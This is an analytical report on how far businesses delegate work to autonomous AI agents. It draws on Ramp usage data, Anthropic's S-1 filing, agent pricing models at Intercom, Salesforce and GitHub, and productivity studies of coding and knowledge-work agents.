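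| Sunday's share of ordinary AI use (*h*) | Round-the-clock share (*a*), late 2025 | Round-the-clock share (*a*), mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 6.5% | 42% | none |

If employees' own use of AI follows the same weekly pattern as card payments, the 2026 figure implies that round-the-clock agents use no tokens. If only 3% of employees' use falls on a Sunday, such agents could account for 29% of all tokens. The 3% figure is quite plausible, because office work with a chatbot could easily drop further at weekends than card payments do. Company cards also pay for travel, meals and automatic subscription renewals, which don't require anyone to be at a desk.

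The first row shows that evenly spread use couldn't exceed 44% of the total, even if nobody used AI by hand on Sundays. So Kharazian and Stevens are right that agents running day and night don't account for most of the tokens in their data.

The late 2025 figures imply that round-the-clock agents accounted for between 42% and 69% of business use, which seems too high because agents were less capable then and fewer people had them. More likely, programmers, especially at startups, were using AI heavily at weekends, which would have raised Sunday's share. A change in those habits could also have lowered it, so the fall is weak evidence about whether agents became more or less autonomous.

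Holidays explain only a small part of the decline. People miss weekdays at work around Thanksgiving and Christmas, which raises Sunday's share of use in the fourth quarter. But even if holidays removed a tenth of weekday use, a Sunday share of 6.3% would rise only to about 6.9%.

A change in the mix of customers could explain more. Suppose startups always do 10% of their AI use on Sundays and other firms always do 5%. If startups' share of all tokens falls from 90% to 45% as larger companies join, Sunday's share falls from 9.5% to about 7.3%, even though no firm has changed its habits. That would be nearly two-thirds of the drop Ramp found.

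The mix probably changed. Kharazian and Stevens don't name their dataset, but Ramp has a product for managing token spending that would supply this kind of information. Bacudo (2026), in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*, reports that Ramp developed it with more than 1,300 businesses that manage over 100 trillion tokens a month. Ramp opened early access only in April 2026, so it would have imported any 2025 usage data when firms connected their accounts. The Paypers reports that token spending across Ramp's customers had increased 20.7 times since June 2025. With that much growth, the firms that use the most tokens now may be quite different from those that used the most in late 2025. Ramp cautions that the sample isn't representative of all the AI spending it sees.

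Growth also means that Sunday use could have risen while its share fell. The number of Sunday tokens rose if total use grew by more than about 56% between the two quarters, which it almost certainly did. Agents may well be doing far more work at weekends than a year ago, while employees' weekday use has grown even faster.

A reader raised a further objection in a comment on Kharazian's newsletter. Customers send most of their requests on weekdays, so an agent that answered every one without human help would still do most of its work from Monday to Friday. The same is true of an agent that processes invoices when suppliers send them or reviews code when programmers submit it.

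Another reader suggested that firms give agents more freedom only after the agents have proved accurate, so the number of agents can grow faster than their autonomy. In that case, the weekly pattern would stay the same even as firms deployed many more agents. Karnofsky expected a similar gradual loosening of review.

Some firms may also be discouraging weekend use. Bacudo lists a $1,600 spike in one user's spending over a weekend among the possible savings that Ramp's product had found. If finance departments treat an agent that runs all weekend as a sign of waste, employees will learn to switch it off on Fridays.

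An AI system can count as an agent without working around the clock. A programmer who gives Codex a bug report has delegated a whole task. Kharazian and Stevens would rightly count this as use that an employee started and supervised. Their test is about whether agents run without anyone starting them, while the economic argument is mainly about how much agents do once someone has started them.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know who or what started each job and who acted on the result. Ramp's token product can't provide this information. According to Ramp's *Set up AI Spend Management*, it imports the number of tokens, their cost and the model used, sometimes with the name of a user or team, but no prompts or responses.

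### Revenue at Anthropic

Anthropic, which sells both a coding agent and an office agent, recently opened its accounts to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies must file this document before they sell shares to the American public, and Anthropic's is dated 26 October. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of each year. The 2025 total and the second-quarter figure come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and the third-quarter figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

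| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion |
| All of 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

AI companies more often announce *run-rate revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May and over $65 billion by the end of July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) warns that such figures can mislead because they count a full year of revenue from large customers who might leave. API customers can leave especially easily.

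Anthropic's accounts so far support its run rate. A rate of $65 billion a year is about $5.4 billion a month, and Anthropic took in an average of $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. But that the two figures are so close also suggests that revenue grew little after July. Quarterly growth slowed from about 140% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, and notes claims that people use less AI in the summer.

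These totals cover everything Anthropic sells, so they don't show how much revenue comes from agents. Usage-based sales, in which customers pay for the amount of computing they use, made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. That figure includes customers without agents, such as a firm that uses the API to sort incoming emails into categories, and leaves out some agent use, such as by programmers who use Claude Code through a subscription.

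According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, large companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude for work other than coding. At $75 a month, a customer would need over 1,100 users to spend $1 million a year. Yet more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the year to September, and about 250 of those paid at least $10 million. Together with the 72% of spending that comes from engineering teams in Ramp's data, this suggests that coding and customers' own software bring in most of the money.

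The office agent, Claude Cowork, is harder to assess. Anthropic says in its filing that more people had adopted Cowork than had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its launch. But Claude Code launched in February 2025, when Anthropic had far fewer customers to offer it to. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chat product, as OpenAI plans to do with Chat and Work. Once a single subscription covers both quick questions and multi-step jobs, even the seller may struggle to tell how much revenue comes from each.

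A few large buyers also account for much of Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's top five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of those payments may look like ordinary cloud bills to an outside observer such as Ramp.

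Adding up the revenue of several agent companies would also count some money twice, because many of them build on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a bank pays a startup $100 for a support agent and the startup passes $40 of it to Anthropic, the two companies together report $140 of revenue, although the bank spent only $100.

Even so, Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence of demand. It covered about 96% of the company's operating expenses in the first half of 2026, including research and the computing used to train new models, so customers aren't buying only because Anthropic charges far less than its costs. Most customers also don't seem to be locked in, since much of the revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Firms that found Claude useless could have stopped paying.

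However, the amount businesses spend on AI doesn't show how autonomously it works. Anthropic would record the same $10,000 in revenue from a firm whose agent works overnight and sends code straight to customers as from a firm whose ten programmers approve every edit the AI makes. Usage-based revenue can even rise when an agent works badly, because customers pay for the tokens used in both failed attempts and retries.

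Some of the purchases have little to do with firms delegating work. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

### What investors are paying for

Unlike customers, who pay for what an agent can do today, investors pay for its maker's expected future earnings. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about 20 times its run-rate revenue that month. Nolan reports that by October it was aiming to list its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. That is 22 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These valuations make sense only if investors expect much more growth.

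Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 came mostly from investors' growing optimism about the company rather than from its business of selling AI. The loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss, which reflects the business of selling AI, was only $693 million.

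The filing also describes much more ambitious uses than what customers do now. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to carry out assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once. Investors who believe this are betting on agents with far more autonomy than those in Anthropic's usage data, where the median turn in Claude Code lasted under a minute. These investors may be right, but the amount they invest is not evidence that they are.

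Funding doesn't measure how much a company spends on agents. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised as of October. Customers' payments covered most of its costs.

Yearly totals of venture funding for "agent companies" also depend on which companies are counted. Anthropic sells chatbots, agents and access to models, and counting its May funding round adds $65 billion to the total for 2026. That could easily outweigh any change in funding at hundreds of smaller companies. Startups also have a reason to describe their products as agents when investors are looking for agents, so a total could grow rapidly because companies had changed their descriptions. A more informative series would follow a fixed group of companies and compare the money they raise with what customers pay them.

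Spending on data centres doesn't reveal whether a company expects chatbots, agents or model training to grow, because the same chips can be used for all three. Franzen reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases will cost about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These commitments show how much Anthropic could lose if growth stops, because it must pay for the capacity for years while many of its customers can leave at any time.

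AI revenue depends partly on investment. The firms that spend most on AI in Ramp's data are largely venture-backed, so some of what they pay OpenAI and Anthropic is investors' money. The Algorithmic Bridge makes a similar point about the AI companies among the two firms' biggest customers. If investors lost confidence, these companies would have less to spend, and revenue from agents could fall even if the agents worked as well as before. A purchase that an established manufacturer makes out of its profits is therefore better evidence that agents pay for themselves than an equal purchase by a startup that has just raised money.

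Expectations can also fall while purchases rise. Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter results, although its revenue had grown 45% in three months. AI shares fell more widely in autumn 2026, sometimes for reasons unrelated to what customers were buying. Kharazian points out that investors marked down SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, after the Democrats won the November elections, because of Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. In October, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid for SpaceXAI's products had risen from 4.1% to 6.3%.

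## How agents are priced

The unit a firm pays by sometimes shows whether it bought assistance or finished work, which its total spending on AI doesn't show. Customer-service agents are the clearest example of payment for finished work, since several sellers charge a dollar or two for each case the agent closes. GitHub used to charge a flat fee for its coding agent but now charges for the computing the agent uses, whether or not it succeeds. Much office software is still priced per employee, even when it includes agents.

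### What each unit of sale assumes

A *per-seat* price is a fixed fee for each person who uses the software. CX Today's *Salesforce's Outcome-Based Pricing* explains that business software companies built their model around human access, so a customer that hired more people bought more seats. The model suits tool AI because a person can ask only so many questions in a day, which keeps the seller's computing costs predictable. Agents undermine the model because one user can set several agents running for hours, and an agent that answers a firm's customers overnight may have no user at the firm.

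Under *usage-based* pricing, the buyer pays for the computing an agent consumes or the number of actions it takes, whether or not it succeeds, so the buyer bears the risk of failure. Under *outcome-based* pricing, the buyer pays only for successful results, and the seller bears the computing cost of failures. If each attempt costs the seller 30 cents and the price is 99 cents per success, the seller loses money unless the agent succeeds more than about 30% of the time. If the seller instead charged 40 cents per attempt, it would make money at any success rate. An offer to charge by result is therefore some evidence that the seller trusts its agent.

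Under outcome pricing, however, the seller takes on only a small part of the risk. If an agent wrongly promises a customer a $500 refund, the seller loses at most its 99-cent fee, while the buyer has to deal with the promised refund. In the break-even condition for delegation, an outcome price reduces the buyer's computing cost for failed jobs but not the cost of rework or missed errors.

The unit of sale is also a poor indicator of how autonomous a product is. A vendor can charge per resolved case for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, and a programmer with a flat subscription can let an agent run all afternoon.

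### Coding agents and the flat fee

GitHub Copilot began as a code-completion tool, and a flat fee suited it well. By 2026 it could also run long coding sessions across a whole codebase, and GitHub (2026) stated that "agentic usage is becoming the default". Copilot's plans counted "premium requests", so a quick chat question and an autonomous session lasting several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference in cost. According to Neowin's *It's official* (2026), GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its individual paid plans and its student plan shortly before it announced a new pricing system in April.

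Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged for tokens at each model's published rate. Subscriptions cost the same as before, but they now work as prepayments. A firm on the Business plan pays $19 a month per user and gets the same amount in credits. It can pool the credits, so a firm with 100 seats has $1,900 a month to share, and a few people who run agents all day may use most of it. Once the credits run out, the firm can pay for more or stop, so the number of users no longer determines how much AI it gets.

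GitHub still sells its original tool, code completion, for a flat fee, with unlimited use on every paid plan. It meters its agent and also chat, though chat uses far fewer tokens per request than the agent does. OpenAI exempts quick chat from its shared token allowance. Anthropic at first charged a higher flat fee for Cowork by offering it only on its expensive plans. These pricing choices are better evidence than product names that agents differ from tools, because a seller that gets the distinction wrong loses money.

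Under a flat fee, another agent session costs users nothing extra until they reach a usage limit, so people will delegate jobs they wouldn't pay for separately. Some of the growth in agent use in early 2026 probably depended on sellers' willingness to lose money on heavy users. Copilot's business customers didn't face the full pricing change until September, because GitHub gave them extra credits from June to August ($30 a month instead of $19 on the Business plan).

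### A price per closed case

Intercom, a customer-service software company since renamed Fin after its agent, charges $0.99 for each customer problem the agent resolves. My AskAI, a competitor, notes in *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026) that the price hasn't changed since Fin launched in 2023. If the price followed the cost of computing, it would have changed considerably in three years. Buyers seem to compare it with wages instead. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom employee explains that customers often know what it costs to have their own staff resolve a problem.

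Sierra, a startup that sells customer-service agents, also charges only when the agent completes its task (董, *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information). Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, introduced similar pricing in July 2026, at $2 per resolution.

This example estimates what a buyer saves at a firm with 1,000 customer conversations a month. CallSphere, which sells AI phone and chat agents, puts the human cost at roughly $5 to $8 per conversation and Fin's resolution rate at 67%. Both figures come from a vendor's blog, so they are only assumptions here, with $6 as the human cost. The later rows add complications cumulatively.

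| Assumption | Fin's fees | Staff costs | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle all 1,000 conversations | none | $6,000 | $6,000 | none |
| Fin resolves 670, and the other 330 cost staff $6 each | $663 | $1,980 | $2,643 | 56% |
| The 330 are harder and cost $10 each, and Fin bills for 100 of them | $762 | $3,300 | $4,062 | 32% |
| One in ten of the 670 "resolved" customers phones later, at $10 a call | $762 | $3,970 | $4,732 | 21% |

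The third row matters most. Agents tend to resolve the easy cases, which were also the cheapest for staff to handle, so comparing $0.99 with the average human cost of $6 exaggerates the saving. If the hard cases cost $10, the easy ones would have to cost about $4 for the average to be $6. The firm also saves no cash unless it cuts staff hours or reassigns the people it frees.

The example leaves out seat fees. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* points out that Intercom still charges per seat for the software that human staff use, and adds Fin's fees on top. Firms that use Fin with another company's help desk must also commit to a minimum number of resolutions, according to Fin, which returns some of the risk to the buyer.

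Whether a vendor charges per conversation or per resolution changes how often an agent must succeed to save money. If a human conversation costs $6 and the agent costs $2 per conversation, the agent must resolve more than a third of conversations to save money. At $2 per resolution, it saves money at any success rate, provided the cases it resolves would have cost more than $2 each and its failures don't create extra work. Pricing per resolution therefore lets a firm try a mediocre agent at little cost, which should speed up adoption.

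### Who decides that a case is resolved

The seller defines what counts as a billable outcome, and its software usually applies that definition. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to its charges, lists two kinds of resolution. In a "confirmed" resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped". In an "assumed" one, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

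A customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to staff. Intercom can also charge for some customers who have asked for a person. If the firm using Fin has set it to collect information before a handover, and the customer then stops replying, the conversation counts as resolved.

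Other rules favour the buyer. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It doesn't charge when Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. But the charge would stand if a customer gave up on the chat and phoned the company, because they wouldn't have returned to the same conversation.

Intercom charges for some outcomes that end with a person taking over. A firm pays $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the firm wrote to end by handing the customer to staff. In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a potential customer meets the firm's criteria and, for instance, books a call with a salesperson. Fin's revenue from outcomes would therefore overstate how many customers it served without human help.

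In announcing its Help Agent, Salesforce promised not to charge if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. But an unhappy customer who says nothing is hard to tell from a satisfied one. Salesforce reports that its agents resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, and a figure like that depends heavily on how the company counts customers who say nothing.

Buyers can look up each conversation that Intercom billed, but checking one can cost more than the fee in dispute. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs three minutes per conversation, each check costs $1.50. A firm would do better to contact a small random sample of customers whose conversations were marked "resolved" and negotiate over the error rate.

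Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wants to go further and charge for business results. 董 describes this as charging $2 because the agent earned the customer $20 or $40. This pricing would be closer to what buyers want, but harder to settle. The payments company Stripe has warned that extra sales may come from a marketing campaign, a product change or the season, and that customers will dispute the agent's credit for those sales unless the contract has clear rules.

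### Salesforce's changes of direction

Salesforce sells agents under the name Agentforce and has changed the price list repeatedly. *Salesforce Runs Three Agentforce Pricing Models Simultaneously* (2026) dates the original price to October 2024, and Salesforce's own announcements cover most of the later changes.

| Date | Unit of sale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Conversation | $2 |
| May 2025 | Action by an agent | $0.10 |
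| June 2025 | Employee | from $125 a month |
| By December 2025 | Whole company | fixed fee for two or three years |
| July 2026 | Resolved case | $2 |
| September 2026 | Employee, with credits for agents' actions | $195 to $550 a month |

Most of these pricing options remain on sale together. Charging per action instead of per conversation made simple work much cheaper. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer where an order is, which takes two actions and costs $0.20 instead of $2. A conversation would need twenty actions to cost as much as before. The charge per action is a usage price, although Salesforce (2025) presented it as tying price to results, because an agent can take five actions and still leave the problem unsolved.

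Vendors returned to per-seat pricing because customers disliked unpredictable bills. In December 2025, TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reported that Benioff had described customers pushing back against per-conversation charges. Gartner licensing specialist Jan Cook made a similar point about buyers of generative AI in a Register article republished by Resultsense (2025). The article warns that most of the new per-seat contracts include a second measure, such as "AI units", so a heavy user may still reach a limit.

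Per-seat pricing returned mainly for agents that employees use. The $125 add-on gives employees unmetered use of agents. Salesforce kept charging by the conversation or the action for agents that serve a firm's customers, which have no employee to assign a seat to.

The fixed fee for a whole company does cover both kinds. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes it as unlimited use of Agentforce and some other products. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief revenue officer at the time, said the company could accept losing money on some of these deals because customers who used agents that heavily would stay for decades. The price of such a contract is a very poor measure of how much work the agents do.

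The editions launched in September 2026 combine seats with credits, but most of the price is for seats. The predecessor of the most expensive edition also cost $550 per user per month and included 2.5 million credits per company per year, worth $12,500 at list price. A company with 100 users would have paid $660,000 a year, with credits making up about 2% of that.

Since May 2025, Salesforce has also let some customers convert user licences into credits for agents, or credits back into licences. In its August 2026 earnings call, Salesforce (2026) reported that seats for its sales, service and Slack products had grown over the year, and that bookings of its per-user AI packages had more than doubled in a quarter. This is evidence against agents rapidly replacing the people who use Salesforce, since customers should then be converting licences into credits and the number of seats should fall.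 However, a growing customer base could hide lost seats at individual firms.

The newest change ties price to an agent's autonomy. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), Salesforce now distinguishes agents that work for particular business users from more autonomous agents that work for the company as a whole. The more autonomous agents use credits when they connect to Salesforce through its MCP server, a standard connection between AI systems and other software. Salesforce evidently expects enough of this traffic to justify charging for it.

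### When the bill limits use

Usage-based pricing lets agents do more work than a per-seat fee would cover, but it also gives finance departments a reason to stop the agents. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 20% of respondents at organisations that use AI reported that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained its use. The share ranged from 25% in technology to 12% in consumer goods and retail. About one in ten reported limits on chatbots, with similar shares for coding agents and other agents, so the constraint wasn't specific to agents.

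Tinkoff and colleagues found that 18% of high performers, the small group that credits AI with at least 5% of profit, had limited coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of other respondents. This is partly because high performers are twice as likely to be scaling coding agents. Adjusting for that reduces the threefold difference to about one and a half times. The sample is also small, since 18% of the 92 high performers is about 17 people. Still, the result suggests that cost becomes a problem after agents prove useful, because firms have little reason to limit agents that nobody wants to use.

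The one-month drop of 21% in token prices in Ramp's data didn't reduce what its customers paid. Kharazian reports that their October spending rose by 2.1% on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% on Anthropic's. If their total token spending rose by about 1%, they used roughly 28% more tokens, which offset the whole price cut. The most capable models' share of spending rose slightly, so firms don't seem to have paid less per token mainly by switching to weaker models.

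The cost of a job depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. In the earlier example, a job takes 1,000 tokens in chat and 20,000 with an agent. Token prices would have to fall by 21% every month for more than a year before the agent cost as little as chat did at the start. The 21% fall was for a single month, and it is unreasonable to expect it to repeat for that long.

Bills have risen steeply. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports that the monthly cost of the median user's tokens at a typical company rose from about $5 to $81 in ten months. The $81 is more than four times the value of the credits in a Copilot Business seat. At companies at the 75th percentile, the figure rose from $10 to $170. These increases reflect both more jobs per person and more tokens per job, and Jellyfish's data can't show how much each contributed without a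 count of jobs. Some of the tokens may be avoidable. MarketScale, summarising a McKinsey article from July 2026, reports that refining responses accounts for 60% of the cost of agents, and that firms often use expensive models for routine tasks.

ITPro reports that Uber used up its AI budget and that Accenture asked employees to stop using AI for basic tasks as costs rose sharply. Basic tasks are often the ones that suit a chatbot, so a firm that is short of money may cut back on casual assistance before it cuts agents that do valuable work.

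In a survey of more than 900 engineers and managers by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, 30% regularly ran into token or usage limits, according to halfbuilt. Careful engineers with large jobs, such as migrating a codebase, and less experienced people who needed many attempts to get usable output were the most likely to reach them. A cap on tokens restricts both groups, although only the second is wasting much money.

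A firm may impose a cap even when an agent saves more than it costs. In the earlier break-even example, an agent added $8 in computing costs and saved $100 in wages. The firm is invoiced for the $8 within weeks, but a salaried employee costs the same that month whether or not the agent saved them time. Many firms also lack the information to compare costs with savings. In KPMG's (2026) survey, only 54% of technology leaders said that their AI operating costs were fully visible and actively monitored.

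Few firms seem to be giving up on AI. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on it over the next year, and 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. For those organisations, part of the spending on tokens replaces spending on software licences.

### How much buyers pay for completed work

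Payment by result has spread furthest in customer service, where cases are short and numerous and the price per case is easy to compare with the cost of staff. It is only starting to reach other work. 董 reports that OpenAI has begun to offer some large customers the option to pay only when its AI completes a task. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, promises credits of up to $10 million if a business customer doesn't get engineering work worth at least what it paid. The customer and Cognition must still agree on what the work was worth.

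The most common change across business software has been to combine pricing models. *Salesforce Runs Three Agentforce Pricing Models Simultaneously* reports that the share of companies relying mainly on per-seat pricing fell from 21% to 15%, while the share with hybrid pricing rose from 27% to 41%. Hybrid pricing often means a per-seat fee plus usage charges, as with Copilot, so most of this change is a move towards charging for computing and actions. This is evidence that per-seat pricing no longer suits heavy use, which fits a shift to agents, but buyers of these products still bear the cost when an agent fails.

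Salesforce's newer pricing has hardly changed its overall business. S&P Global (2026) notes that the company is expanding usage-based and outcome-based pricing, but more than 95% of its revenue is still "ratable", meaning that it accrues evenly over the length of a contract, as subscription revenue does. Very little of the company's revenue therefore depends on whether an agent finished a particular job. Some of the ratable contracts do include agents, so the 95% can't all be counted as spending on tools.

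The average price of an agent's work may soon be harder to follow. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Salesforce published quarterly results on 2 December 2026 without a revenue figure for Agentforce, which it had given in each of the previous four quarters. Salesforce instead gave the number of tasks, which rose to 7.2 billion from 4 billion the quarter before. Agentforce's revenue had been running at about $1.5 billion a year, or $375 million a quarter, which is roughly nine cents for each of those 4 billion tasks. The true figure may differ, because the count may include tasks by agents that customers get as part of another product. To keep that average, Agentforce's revenue would have had to grow by 80% in three months.

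## Experiments and matched comparisons of agents with tools

Programmers seem to produce more with agents than they did with earlier AI tools, but it isn't clear how much of the gain remains after counting the time of everyone involved. Two studies followed programmers who already had AI tools when agents arrived, and found that they merged 24% and 39% more code changes. Neither study randomly assigned people to an agent or a tool, which would be the cleanest test of whether agents outperform tools on net. Outside programming, the closest comparison relies on estimates of how long people would have taken to do the same work.

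### Merged code at Cursor's customers and at Microsoft

Cursor is a code editor with autocomplete and an agent. In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago examined what happened when the agent became the editor's default mode. He compared organisations that were already using Cursor before the agent came out with organisations that weren't using it during the study. The first group's rate of merged pull requests rose 39% relative to the second group's trend. Schulz summarises the results for Cursor in *The productivity impact of coding agents*.

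Because the first group already had Cursor's older features, the 39% is roughly the effect of adding an agent to a tool. The average merged pull request didn't change significantly in length or in the number of files changed, so programmers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also didn't undo merged changes significantly more often. But firms that bought Cursor early may have been growing faster than the others, or changing how they wrote software in other ways, and either would inflate the estimate. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result.

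Senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent, while junior developers were more likely to accept code from autocomplete. Schulz had expected the opposite, and suggests that experienced people may give agents better instructions or feel more confident judging the results. If so, part of the gain from agents depends on scarce human skill.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied their own employer, Microsoft, in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. Its engineers had used GitHub Copilot in their code editors for years, first for completion and chat and later as an agent. In early 2026, many began using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, agents that programmers run by typing commands in a text window. The study therefore compares these agents with a mixture of tools and an older kind of agent, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it would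 against tools alone.

The researchers took engineers who used one of the new agents in the week of 5 January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They based the estimate on 15 months of earlier data and the output of colleagues who never used either agent. Through 29 April, the adopters merged 24.0% more than the estimate, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers tested the method with a false rollout date in the previous October, they found a change of −1.1%, so the method doesn't show a gain when there was no rollout. It can't rule out that the people who tried an agent in the first week also had more code to write that winter.

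The gain persisted through April. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the early gain in open-source projects that adopted Cursor had disappeared by the third month.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. The second figure is a poor guide to the effect of daily use, because meetings and leave change how much time engineers have both to run agents and to merge code.

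Counts of merged pull requests don't account for human time, so if engineers worked longer hours, the extra code would still count as a gain. They also leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. Suppose an engineer works 160 hours a month and merges ten pull requests, each of which takes a colleague half an hour to review. With an agent, the engineer merges 12.4 in the same hours, but each takes an hour to review. Total working time rises from 165 to 172.4 hours, and output per hour rises by about 19% instead of 24%. Review would have to become much slower than that to cancel the gain.

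Computing costs are also unlikely to cancel the gain. If merged code were a fair measure of value, 24% more of it from an engineer who costs $15,000 a month would be worth $3,600. According to Jellyfish, the median user at a typical company uses $81 worth of tokens a month. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that merged code measures value, since a pull request can fix a serious fault or add a feature that nobody wants.

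Engineers who had already used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the Copilot CLI agent, but their odds of continuing to use it were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who hadn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this was because the existing Copilot users had a familiar alternative to fall back on.

### The same request in a search assistant and an agent

Perplexity sells a tool, Search, which looks things up and answers questions, and an agent, Computer, which carries out whole tasks. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, looked for pairs of sessions, one in each product, that the same user had opened with almost the same request. This controls for the person and, roughly, for the task, which the studies of merged code couldn't do.

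In these matched sessions, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes and Search for 33 seconds. The researchers estimate that Computer reduced the time needed to complete a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%.

However, nobody timed the people. Yang describes the method in an article also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. For Search, the researchers took the steps that Computer had carried out, removed the research that Search could do, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for the rest. For Computer, they added an assumed ten minutes of human oversight to its 26 minutes of work, which gives the 36-minute total.

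Yang calculates that Computer would still be faster if oversight took up to four hours, 24 times the assumed ten minutes. The estimate of how long the work would take a person using Search is more doubtful, because it assumes that the person would have needed to do everything Computer did. An agent might build a spreadsheet and a set of slides for someone who wanted three paragraphs. The estimated times for individual steps would have to be about seven times too high to eliminate the time saving, but an error that large could easily happen when the user wanted much less than the agent produced.

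Some people probably repeated a request in Computer because the answer from Search wasn't enough, and those are the tasks that suit an agent best. This could also help explain why users seemed dissatisfied 55% less often with Computer. The researchers judged dissatisfaction from the user's next message, so a user who hadn't noticed a mistake in a report could still count as satisfied.

An earlier study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), compared people and agents on 16 realistic tasks that involved skills such as data analysis, writing and design. Agents finished 88% to 97% faster than people and cost 90% to 96% less, which is close to Perplexity's estimates, but their work was of lower quality and sometimes included fabricated material. People became 24.3% more efficient when they used AI to help with steps in their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they used it to automate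 the work, mostly because they spent time checking and debugging.

That result contradicts the prediction that agents outperform tools on net, at least for 2025 systems. It covers few tasks, and newer agents make fewer mistakes for people to find. But it shows that an agent can do its part of a job almost instantly and still leave a person with more work than before.

Time savings also overstate the value of work that people would otherwise have skipped. Yang reports that 23% of requests to Computer included a kind of activity that the users hadn't attempted in Search. If a report would take four hours with Search and someone whose time is worth $60 an hour chooses not to write it, the report is presumably worth less than $240 to them, so counting all four hours as a saving would exaggerate the benefit.

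Computer didn't replace Search, since people who adopted the agent went on to make more Search queries a day than similar people who hadn't. Yang suggests this is because an agent takes more effort to instruct and check, but each further step takes little, so the agent is better than Search only for longer tasks.

### What the randomised experiments tested

The best experiment on an office tool is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, who gave some workers an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. The experiment covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies over six months, according to The Decoder. In the second half, active users spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less after hours. The researchers found no clear sign that people spent the time they saved on other tasks. Johnston and colleagues likewise note little evidence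 that people changed how many tasks they did, or which ones.

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, a useful benchmark for what a tool alone can do. But subtracting it from Microsoft's 24% wouldn't show how much better agents are, because one study measured time spent on email and the other measured merged code. The figure for the tool is also much more trustworthy than the figure for the agents, because it comes from a randomized experiment.

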